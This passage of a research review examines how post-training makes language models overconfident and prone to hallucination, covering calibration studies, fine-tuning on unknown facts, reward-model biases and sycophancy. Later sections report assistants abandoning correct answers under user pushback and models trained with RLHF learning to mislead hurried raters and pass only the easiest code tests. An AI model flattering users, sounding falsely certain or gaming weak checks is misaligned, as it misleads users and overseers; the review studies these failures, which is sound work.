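| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every chat model was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. On average, training accounted for 83% of the rise in calibration error and the chat format for the rest. The two Llama models were again the most sensitive to format, which contributed about half of their increase. The two studies' estimates of the format's effect differ, perhaps because multiple-choice questions fix the form of the answer and open-ended questions don't. In both studies, some of the overconfidence remained without the chat format.

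Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured stated confidence. They showed a model each of the four options as a proposed answer and asked how confident it was, from 0 to 100%, that the answer was correct. The average calibration error was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for chat models in chat format. Only one in four proposed answers was correct, so a model that always answered "90%" would have an error of 0.65. Base models' good calibration therefore didn't extend to their stated confidence, and post-training made the calibration of stated confidence worse too.

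Chat models also rated an answer as more likely to be correct when it appeared in the assistant's turn, as though the model had written it, than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn. The gap averaged 18 percentage points, and for GPT-5.2 it was 11. Many of these answers were ones the model would not have chosen, so the format itself raised the rating. The researchers recommend putting a model's answer in the user's turn when asking how reliable the answer is, which requires no retraining.

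### The same answer scored by both models

A chat model often gives a different answer from its base model, so a difference in their confidence could partly reflect the change of answer. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *BaseCal* by using the same answer for both models. They had a chat model answer each question in its own words, then gave the base model the same prompt and answer and recorded the average probability it assigned to the answer's tokens. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct, and people checked a sample of its judgements.

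On TriviaQA, answers from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had a calibration error of 0.173 using the chat model's own probabilities and 0.031 using the base model's. The same change reduced the error from 0.212 to 0.027 for Olmo2-7B and from 0.341 to 0.112 for Qwen2.5-7B. The answers, and therefore their accuracy, were the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the probabilities.

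The improvement in expected calibration error doesn't necessarily mean that the model's confidence better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain that a model can bring this error close to zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. A base model also assigns lower probability to a chat model's phrasing in general, and lower confidence alone would reduce overconfidence. Tan and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, which a model can't minimise by giving every answer the same confidence. It improved too, but by less, from 0.209 to 0.172 for Llama 3.1 8B.

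Base models were poorly calibrated on some questions. On SQuAD, a harder set when models answer without the accompanying text, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a calibration error of 0.296, compared with 0.526 for the chat version. A base model's probabilities are more reliable than its chat version's, but they can still be far too high.

Tan and colleagues then tried to recover the base model's probabilities without running it. They trained a linear map from the chat model's last internal state to the base model's, using questions but no information on which answers were correct. With this map, the calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B, nearly as low as with the base model. So post-training had left much of the information in the network but changed how the output probabilities reflect it.

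### From one stage to the next

Few companies release the intermediate versions of their models from each stage of post-training, so researchers rely on open projects to see at which stage the change happens. Huang and colleagues tested four versions of Llama 3.1 8B from Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training programme. The last column of the table shows the uncertainty about the answer's first token as the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty.

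| Version | Confident errors | Wrong share of answers at 0.95 or more | Equally likely first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% | 38 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% | 17 |
| After preference training | 621 | 12% | 9 |
| After outcome rewards | 852 | 13% | 7 |

Each stage narrowed the distribution and added confident errors, and preference training added the most errors. Answers stayed between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens long, so length can explain little of the increase in these errors.

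Answer length does distort the comparison in the paper's other sequence, which starts from an earlier Mistral-7B. Confident errors fall from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rise to 655 after preference training. The fine-tuned model answered in sentences of about 10 to 12 tokens, whose ordinary words pulled the average below the 0.95 threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, it made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 compared with 1,341. After preference training, wrong answers averaged 41 tokens, so many of the 655 may reflect the fluency of the sentences more than confidence in the names.

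The calibration of the Olmo2 models in *BaseCal* also got worse at each stage. On TriviaQA, the calibration error was 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after preference training and 0.212 after training with outcome rewards. If the base model's own error was close to the 0.027 it achieved when scoring the final model's answers, most of the increase had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

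*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found a different pattern in another version of Mistral-7B. The paper groups differently worded answers by meaning before measuring calibration, which avoids the problem of sentence length. The model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning alone were better calibrated. The paper attributes this to DPO's loss, which doesn't reward probabilities that match the frequencies in the training data, as the cross-entropy loss used in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning does.

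That theory explains why preference training can harm calibration, but not why supervised fine-tuning harmed it in two of the three sequences. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the frequencies in a set of example conversations, which may differ from how often the model itself is right. If the examples always answer with a correct name, a model that doesn't know the name can still learn that a name should come next.

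### What happens in the late layers

Huang and colleagues also looked for where in the network high confidence arises. Mistral-7B processes each token in 32 successive layers. The researchers used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to each layer's output, to see which token would have scored highest if processing had stopped there. Up to layer 26, the scores of the top two tokens differed by at most 0.3 points. Within the next three layers, the gap grew to more than 4 points, which makes the top token about 55 times as likely as the second.

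This late surge, which the paper presents as the origin of overconfidence, also occurred in base models and in correct answers. The researchers selected answers that ended with a probability of 0.95 or more, and any such answer needs a large gap by the last layer. The result shows when a confident answer forms but doesn't identify what post-training changed. The logit lens may also miss information in earlier layers, because it reads them with a step that the model learned to apply only to the last layer.

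The same paper offers evidence of such information. Simple classifiers using the model's state at layer 16 could rank a confident correct answer above a confident wrong one about three-quarters of the time, and further preference training didn't reduce that rate. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim elsewhere that confident errors give no early warning.

### Limiting the preference loss

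The proposed remedy starts from the DPO loss. For one pair of answers it is

$$L = \ln\left(1+e^{-m}\right), \qquad m = \beta\left(\ln\frac{p(\text{preferred})}{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{preferred})} - \ln\frac{p(\text{rejected})}{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

where $m$, the margin, measures how much further training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, starting from the reference model. The slope of the loss is $-1/(1+e^m)$. It is −0.5 when the margin is zero and −0.018 when the margin is 4, but it never reaches zero, so the loss always falls if the margin grows. A model that doesn't know which of two names is correct can keep reducing its loss on the pair by making the preferred name more probable.

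Huang and colleagues prove this for the pairs used in training. The proof doesn't show that confidence must also rise on questions outside the training data, and a model can increase the margin by making the rejected answer less likely without concentrating its probability on one name. The evidence for a link to factual errors therefore comes from experiments.

Their modified loss stops rewarding the margin once it reaches a ceiling:

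$$M = 3.8\,e^{-H/\ln|V|}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's prediction for the first token, which measures the model's uncertainty, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The ceiling is 3.8 when the reference model is certain and falls to 1.4 when it gives every token the same probability. A pair above its ceiling no longer affects training.

To test this, the researchers took Mistral-7B's released chat model and trained it further on 3,000 preference pairs, going through them up to ten times. The table gives confident errors on the 22,267 questions.

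| Passes through the pairs | Ordinary DPO | DPO with the ceiling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% |

The 35.3% reduction reported in the paper's abstract was measured after eight passes, in what the paper calls a stress test. Accuracy at that point was 43.8% with ordinary DPO and 47.6% with the ceiling, so the ceiling also prevented a loss of accuracy. After one pass, the ceiling made almost no difference.

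The improvement over the starting point is smaller. The chat model made 1,615 confident errors before any of this training, and eight passes with the ceiling reduced them by only 3.5%. The ceiling mostly prevents repeated preference training from adding more errors, but the paper sometimes labels the starting model "base", which makes the ceiling look as though it undoes the effect of post-training. The experiment doesn't show whether a ceiling applied from the first stage would have kept the count near the base model's 63 or 97.

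### Fewer false statements after post-training

Developers have also reported that post-training makes models more truthful. In tasks where answers should use only a supplied text, such as summaries, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. OpenAI reported a similar gain for GPT-4. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and most of the improvement came with reinforcement learning.

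These gains are real, but they concern different kinds of error from the ones Huang and colleagues counted. An invented detail in a summary is a faithfulness error, which a model can avoid without knowing more about the world. A question about a superstition tests whether the model repeats a popular falsehood, which human raters can easily teach it not to do. Neither test measures whether the model knows a little-known person's birthday or occupation. Ouyang and colleagues note that InstructGPT still made up facts and accepted questions with false premises.

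Post-training can reduce a model's errors while worsening its calibration on the same questions. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B answered 37.2% of questions incorrectly before post-training and 30.9% after it, while its calibration error rose from 0.066 to 0.167. This is possible because calibration depends on how much probability the model gives its top answer, not only on whether that answer is correct.

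Suppose a base model gives three possible answers probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, and its first choice is right 60% of the time on questions like this. If post-training doubles the gaps between the scores, as a temperature of 0.5 would, the probabilities become 81%, 14% and 5%. The first choice is the same and is still right 60% of the time, so the model is now overconfident by 21 points. If post-training also helps the model interpret the questions, and accuracy rises to 70%, it makes a quarter fewer errors than the base model but is still overconfident by 11 points.

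Abstention can produce the same combination. Out of 100 questions, a calibrated base model might answer 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly, with an average confidence of 60%. Its chat version might decline 20 of the questions it would have got wrong and answer the other 80 with an average confidence of 95%. The number of false statements would fall from 40 to 20, but calibration would get worse, because only 75% of the chat model's answers would be right. A program that used the model's probabilities to estimate the number of errors would predict four instead of 20.

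## Experiments that fine-tune models on written answers

To isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning, researchers train copies of one base model on different sets of written answers, then ask every copy the same questions. Much of this work tests a hypothesis that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed in a 2023 talk. He argued that fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up even if every answer in the training data is true.

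### One question, two models

The news site The Decoder reported that one of Schulman's examples was the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" Suppose developers fine-tune two models on this question and a written answer, but only one model had learned the title, *Solo*, in pre-training. What each model learns from fine-tuning depends on the written answer.

| Written answer | Model that knows the title | Model that doesn't know the title |
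|---|---|---|
| "Solo" | Learns to state what it has stored | Learns to give a title without knowing it |
| "I don't know" | Learns to decline a question it could answer | Learns to decline when it lacks the answer |

The model that hasn't learned the title could learn to guess instead of learning the fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives "I don't know" a probability of 50% and spreads the other 50% over possible titles, with 1% on "Solo", the training answer. If fine-tuning shifts all the probability from "I don't know" to the titles and doubles each one, "Solo" rises to 2% and the loss on this question falls by 0.69. The same change lowers the loss on every other training question that the model can't answer, even though it has learned no new facts.

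Goldberg (2023) argued in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model does no harm if it only memorizes the answer about Han Solo, but developers want it to generalize, and examples like this one teach it to make up answers. In that sense, he wrote, supervised training "teaches the model to lie". The people who write the answers can't prevent this because they don't know what the model knows. Copying a stronger model's answers likewise pushes a weaker model to state facts it doesn't know, and to decline questions it could have answered whenever the stronger model declined them.

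Readers of Goldberg's essay objected that a model might simply learn the title if training changes all its parameters, a possibility that needed an experiment to test. One reader also pointed out that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had reported less made-up information after supervised fine-tuning than before. That result came from tasks with a supplied text, while Goldberg's argument concerns questions that a model must answer from memory.

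### What new facts do to old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a base version of Google's PaLM 2 on short questions made from Wikidata. Before fine-tuning, they tested which questions the model could already answer. They put each question to it ten times, each time after a different set of four example questions. Each time, they recorded the greedy answer (the one the model gives at temperature zero) and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question.

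| Category | Share of questions | What the base model answered | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 24% | Greedy answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | 23% | Greedy answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | 17% | Greedy answer never right, but some samples were | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | 36% | Never right | Where is Benedict located? |

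They then built training sets of equal size in which the share of unknown facts ranged from 0% to 100%, and trained a copy of the model on each for up to 50 passes. The test questions covered facts absent from every training set, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in pre-training.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. By 50 passes, it had learned all the examples. Accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% when half the training facts were unknown, and from 37.5% to 25.8% when all of them were.

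A training set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, which alone could lower scores. Gekhman and colleagues therefore deleted the unknown examples and trained again on what remained. When they stopped training early, before the models had learned the unknown facts, the deletion made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the models trained on unknown facts had learned them and scored clearly worse than those trained only on known facts, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. Long training on known facts alone did very little harm.

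Longer training also reduced accuracy on facts that the base model had recalled reliably. The model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly after early stopping, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. Over the same training, its accuracy on unknown test questions rose from 0.6% to 3.2%.

Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relationship with a straight-line fit,

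$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and $u$ is the same for unknown examples. For a training set of only unknown facts, fully learned, the line gives 28.6%, while the measured figure was 25.8%, so it is a rough summary. On seven types of question that were absent from the training data, the penalty for unknown facts was 3.0 instead of 8.3. Learning where unfamiliar places are located, for example, made errors more likely on questions about who founded a company.

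The readers who objected to Goldberg were partly right. A model can learn the new answers, but it forgets some old ones in the process. This result differs somewhat from Schulman's prediction, which is about models inventing answers to questions they can't answer. Every model in this comparison answered every question, whether or not it had learned the answer. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the errors on new types of question come from a learned habit of answering without knowledge, but forgetting alone would explain them equally well. The scores count only correct answers, so they don't show how much probability the models gave to wrong ones.

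Early stopping removed nearly all the harm here, but Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may work less well when a developer trains on many tasks whose performance peaks at different times. Removing every fact that the model doesn't know perfectly isn't ideal either. Training on "highly known" facts gave an accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for "maybe known" facts, mostly because the latter made the model better at other facts that it had only sometimes recalled.

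In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) found that models fine-tuned on well-known facts were more factual than models fine-tuned on obscure ones, according to Gekhman and colleagues' summary. That fits the other results if models are less likely to know obscure facts. But a fact's popularity is only a stand-in for whether a particular model knows it, and the success of the "maybe known" set suggests that the most famous facts aren't always the best training material.

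### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested something closer to Schulman's prediction. They reasoned that when a model can't link a training question to its answer, it can still lower its loss with a good blind guess, which is the single distribution of answers that does best across all such questions:

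$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the written answer to question $i$ and $L$ is the loss. With the cross-entropy loss, the best blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar training examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this guess whenever a user asked it something unfamiliar.

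Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two versions of a set of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in one version and split evenly between B and C in the other. The answers to familiar questions were evenly spread in both. In the second version, guessing evenly among all four letters on an unfamiliar question gives an average loss of 1.39, while guessing evenly between B and C gives only 0.69, so training pushes the model to learn the pattern.

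On familiar test questions, both models gave the highest probability to the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on evenly spread answers moved towards 25% for each letter, and the other model moved towards 50% for B and 50% for C, whichever letter was correct. If the correct letters are evenly spread, B is right only a quarter of the time, even though the second model gives it a 50% probability. The training answers alone can therefore make a model overconfident on questions whose answers it hasn't learned.

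With trivia questions, Kang and colleagues could also test refusals. They compared three ways of writing the answers:

- When every training question had its correct answer, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- When the unfamiliar training questions had the answer "I don't know", the model increasingly said "I don't know" instead, and still answered most familiar questions correctly.
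- When they used the same number of "I don't know" answers without tying them to unfamiliar questions, the model's behavior no longer depended on how familiar a question was.

The last result supports the other half of Schulman's hypothesis. The model had trained on just as many refusals, but it didn't learn to refuse only questions it couldn't answer, so it also refused questions it could answer.

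The same pattern appeared in longer answers. Llama 2 models fine-tuned on ordinary biographies and plot summaries wrote about unfamiliar subjects in as much detail as familiar ones, but with more errors. On average, 47% of the claims in the biographies they wrote and 45% of those in the plot summaries were true. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, a series of short puppet films, the model incorrectly said it was about a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy.

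These experiments used one fairly small model and trained it for one task at a time. Kang and colleagues note that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones. But they changed only the written answers and saw the predicted change in behavior, which is direct evidence that fine-tuning examples shape how a model responds to unfamiliar questions. The experiments don't show that fine-tuning is the only source of the problem. Zucchet and colleagues found that overconfidence about people absent from the training text already appeared during pre-training.

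### Newer models and larger ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment on open models (Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Qwen 2.5). They trained each model on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, test accuracy peaked at 93% in the first pass or two through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at 96%. The other models showed the same trends, so the effect isn't limited to PaLM 2.

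Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented biographies so they knew exactly which facts were new. They further pre-trained a model on some of the biographies, making those facts known, and held back others as unknown. They ran most of their experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B and repeated the key ones on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

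Each person had a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. When Dang and colleagues replaced all the training questions about one of these details with questions about unknown people, accuracy on that detail fell by more than half, even for people the model knew. Accuracy on the other details and on real-world questions also fell, but by less.

They then replaced only some of the questions about one detail with questions about unknown people. If the remaining questions about known people stayed in the training set, accuracy declined slowly at first and dropped sharply only when unknown people dominated. If they removed those remaining questions, so that the model saw only unknown people for that detail, a small number of examples was enough to cause severe errors. Keeping the overall share of new facts low therefore doesn't reliably prevent errors if all the new facts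 are of one kind, as they might be when a company trains a model on its own products. These effects appeared after three passes through the training data, a normal length for fine-tuning, so stopping early may offer less protection than the 2024 results suggested.

Ordinary training data seems to do much less damage. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. Accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% in the base model to 79.5%. They emphasize a fall of 7.4 points, but they measure it from 86.9%, the highest accuracy in any of their training runs. Schulman had predicted that the Alpaca recipe would make small models hallucinate more. This test doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves out facts outside the model's knowledge, which were his concern.

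### Habit, forgetting or false links

Researchers disagree about why learning new facts causes errors on old ones. One explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to answer even when it hasn't stored the answer. If so, any new fact should cause errors. Another is that the network runs out of storage capacity. If so, the errors should depend on how many facts it has to store. Kaplan and colleagues favor a third explanation, interference, in which a new fact disturbs stored facts whose internal representations overlap with its own.

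One experiment tested whether limited capacity causes forgetting by teaching models facts about invented places. Some had names that resemble real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model made errors about real cities such as Milan. Forgetting increased sharply with the number of places that had realistic names, but stayed near zero with the codes, even after a million new facts. New facts use capacity whatever the places are called, so this is strong evidence against limited capacity as the main cause of forgetting.

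The experiment is weaker evidence against a learned habit of guessing. A model can easily distinguish a random code from the name of a city, so it could learn to make up answers about codes and still answer normally about cities. The experiment also measured errors on known facts, whereas Kang and colleagues found default answers on unfamiliar questions. Interference and a habit of guessing may both cause errors, but on different questions.

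Interference can also create false links. Dang and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2025), who found that after a model learns a new fact, the probability of the answer's tokens rises even in unrelated contexts. If "Greece" becomes more probable after the names of many cities, the model loses the right answer about Milan and gains a particular wrong one. This could raise the answer probability of that error, which a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show.

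Dang and colleagues propose another mechanism. They measured how much a model attends to a person's name just before it gives a detail about that person. The more unknown facts the training set contained, the less the model attended to the name and the more errors it made. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention and accuracy. The errors spread mainly to questions that shared words with the new training questions, rather than to questions with a similar meaning.

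Work by Kaplan and colleagues suggests that the weaker attention may be a symptom. They repeated their training while changing only some parts of the network. Besides attention layers, a model has feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to hold much of its factual knowledge.

| Parts that training changed | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
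| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the training set | none to learn | 95.8% |

Training only the feed-forward layers did as much harm as training the whole model, so the harm doesn't require changing the attention layers' parameters. The two findings are compatible because each attention layer works on the output of the feed-forward layers before it, and its attention can shift when that output changes.

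### Writing "I don't know" into the training data

If Schulman is right, developers should be able to reduce invented answers by changing only the written answers to unknown questions. Gekhman and colleagues took their training set in which half the questions were unknown, replaced the answer to each unknown question with "I don't know", and tested the model on the usual questions. The table shows their results, converted to shares of all test questions.

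| Answers to unknown training questions | Length of training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Correct answers | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, training the model to answer "I don't know" to unknown questions removed about three-fifths of its errors, but also about one in six of its correct answers. Most of that loss is presumably needless refusal, though the totals don't show which questions the model declined. More than a fifth of its responses were still wrong. With longer training, accuracy on the questions the model did answer stayed at 61.8% instead of falling as it had before. This suggests that the new facts in the answers to unknown questions had caused the harm. The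 result doesn't show whether those facts taught the model a habit of guessing or interfered with facts it already knew, because training on "I don't know" avoids both.

Zhang and colleagues used the same principle in a 2023 method called R-Tuning, and Gekhman and colleagues report that their own gain in accuracy on answered questions agrees with that earlier work. This measure makes any model that declines often look better than it is. A model that answered only the easiest tenth of the questions would score very well but be of little use. A fair comparison also has to count the correct answers that the model no longer gives.

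The labels also have to fit the model. One model may need to be trained to say "I don't know" to a question that another can answer easily, so a developer who reuses old labels with a better base model would be training it to refuse questions it can answer. Labeling also takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed 170 answers per question, more than 15 million in total, to sort their full collection. Long answers are even harder to label, because a biography may mix familiar and unfamiliar facts, and replacing it with "I don't know" would discard both. Partly for this reason, Kang and colleagues turned to rewards for long answers.

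### Training a model on what it already knows

Developers can instead take the training answers from the model itself. According to Gekhman and colleagues, *FLAME* (2024) compared fine-tuning on text written by the pre-trained model with fine-tuning on text from a version that could look up documents. The text written with retrieved documents made the fine-tuned model less factual. Schulman's hypothesis predicts this, since retrieved documents can supply facts the model lacks. The two kinds of text may also have differed in style or level of detail, so new facts may not be the whole explanation.

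Meta applied the idea when it instruction-tuned Llama 3. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the company kept the examples in line with what the model had learned in pre-training. Huang and colleagues still found far more high-confidence errors in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B than in its base model, though other parts of post-training or the prompt format could explain the difference.

Kaplan and colleagues used a model's own predictions to preserve its old facts while it learned new ones. They trained a model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and then trained the model further on known and unknown facts together. To the usual loss they added a penalty for departing from the saved copy's token probabilities, a technique called self-distillation. Accuracy on other known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did without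 the penalty. Accuracy was 91% with self-distillation, compared with 78% to 84% for methods that limit how far the parameters can move.

On the Alpaca data, self-distillation left the model with 85.2% accuracy on known facts, 5.7 points more than ordinary fine-tuning. A larger model used as a judge chose the self-distilled model's responses to general instructions 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Training only the attention layers gave slightly higher accuracy on known facts, 86.0%, but the judge chose that model's responses only 47.2% of the time.

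Self-distillation never trains the model to decline, so it doesn't cause needless refusals, but it also doesn't help with the Han Solo question if the title was missing from pre-training. A developer might want to combine it with "I don't know" labels, because self-distillation prevents forgetting and the labels reduce guessing. Schulman argued that written examples could show a model how to express doubt or admit an error, but that the model would need reinforcement learning to find out when to do so.

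## Experiments that train models with rewards

Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to express doubt only if doubt receives a higher reward than a false answer, and often it doesn't. Preference training bases the reward on human judgements, and people sometimes prefer a false answer to a true one. The simplest outcome reward gives both "I don't know" and a false answer a score of zero.

### A reward for sounding certain

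A reward model can use any feature that tends to accompany the answers people prefer. Confident wording is a plausible example, since people who know a subject usually write about it more firmly than people who don't. A chat model trained to score well on the reward model can then learn to use confident wording even when its answers are wrong.

A small bias in the reward model can make confident wording much more likely. Suppose the reward model scores a confident version of an answer half a point above a hesitant version of the same answer, and the weight $\beta$ of the drift penalty is 0.1. If preference training reaches its ideal solution, the odds of the confident version over the hesitant one rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, whether or not the answer is true.

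Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for this bias by adding a stated confidence from 0 to 10 to each answer in existing pairs of better and worse answers. When two copies of an answer differed only in this number, the reward models consistently scored the copy with 7 to 10 higher than the copy with 0 to 3, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its pair. When the worse answer had the high number and the better answer had the low one, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than before the numbers were added. Ordinary preference data rarely includes such numbers, so the reward models had little training on this format.

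Leng and colleagues then trained chat models with these rewards. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The last column shows how often the model stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one. Chance would be 50%.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
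| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 58.9% |
| Preference training | 76.4% | 0.173 | 58.2% |
| Preference training with some requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 51.1% |
| The same, with a corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 55.7% |
| The same, with a corrected reward calculation | 77.0% | 0.046 | 58.4% |

The paper concludes that ordinary preference training worsens calibration, but in its results for Llama 3 8B, calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. This was mostly because accuracy rose more than stated confidence did.

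The third row is better evidence because a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence figure, so the reward model scored that figure along with the answer. The resulting model's stated confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. On school mathematics problems that it answered without reasoning, it got 10.5% right and had a calibration error of 0.895. These two numbers add up to 1, which implies that it stated full confidence in every answer.

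Leng and colleagues tried two corrections, neither of which needs to know which answers are true. One trains the reward model further, to prefer high confidence on the better answer of a pair and low confidence on the worse one. The other removes the confidence line, scores the bare answer as $\hat r$, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of earlier scores:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

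Here $s$ is the stated confidence, rescaled to between 0 and 1. High confidence raises the reward for an answer that scores above the average and lowers it for one that scores below. Both corrections reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, neither corrected model ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than the fine-tuned model did, so the gain over ordinary preference training came mostly from lower confidence for right and wrong answers alike. On the school mathematics problems answered without reasoning, the ranking improved slightly, from 52% to 57% with the first correction and 53% with the second.

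### A reward for agreeing

Reward models can also learn to favor agreement with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, the tendency to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. In one test, the researchers replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologized and changed its answer to India.

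When a user suggested a wrong answer but added "I'm really not sure", accuracy still fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants also often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem. They named the right poet when asked directly, so missing knowledge can't explain these errors.

To see whether people favor this behavior, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model using only these features predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Each feature had a modest effect, at most about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to favor truthful answers.

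Training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy. When the researchers selected answers more strongly for their score from Claude 2's reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. All five assistants had already been trained on human feedback, so the first set of tests can't show whether they were less sycophantic before that training.

A newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), weakens the case that preference data teaches flattery. It graded answers in three preference collections, including Anthropic's, and took into account whether the user was right. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. The data doesn't teach flattery on every subject, though it may still reward false agreement on some.

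*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that sycophantic errors don't come from gaps in knowledge. The study found that a small set of attention heads in early layers passes the user's stated opinion forward, which biases the answer the model retrieves. Disabling those heads greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the correct answer the model had first given.

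### A reward for convincing a hurried reader

If raters can't check an answer properly, a model can gain more by making errors hard to notice than by avoiding them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using a standard training method and no instruction to deceive. They trained a version of Llama 2 7B to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They built one reward model from the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and another from human judgements of this task.

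The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter programming model. They found that people who check a program usually write a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of the roughly 34 tests for each problem. This reward correlated more closely with people's verdicts (0.59) than correctness did (0.49).

People then judged the model's outputs on 250 questions for each task, without knowing which version had written them. They had three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten minutes for each program. The last column covers only outputs that were wrong both before and after training.

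| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, task judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

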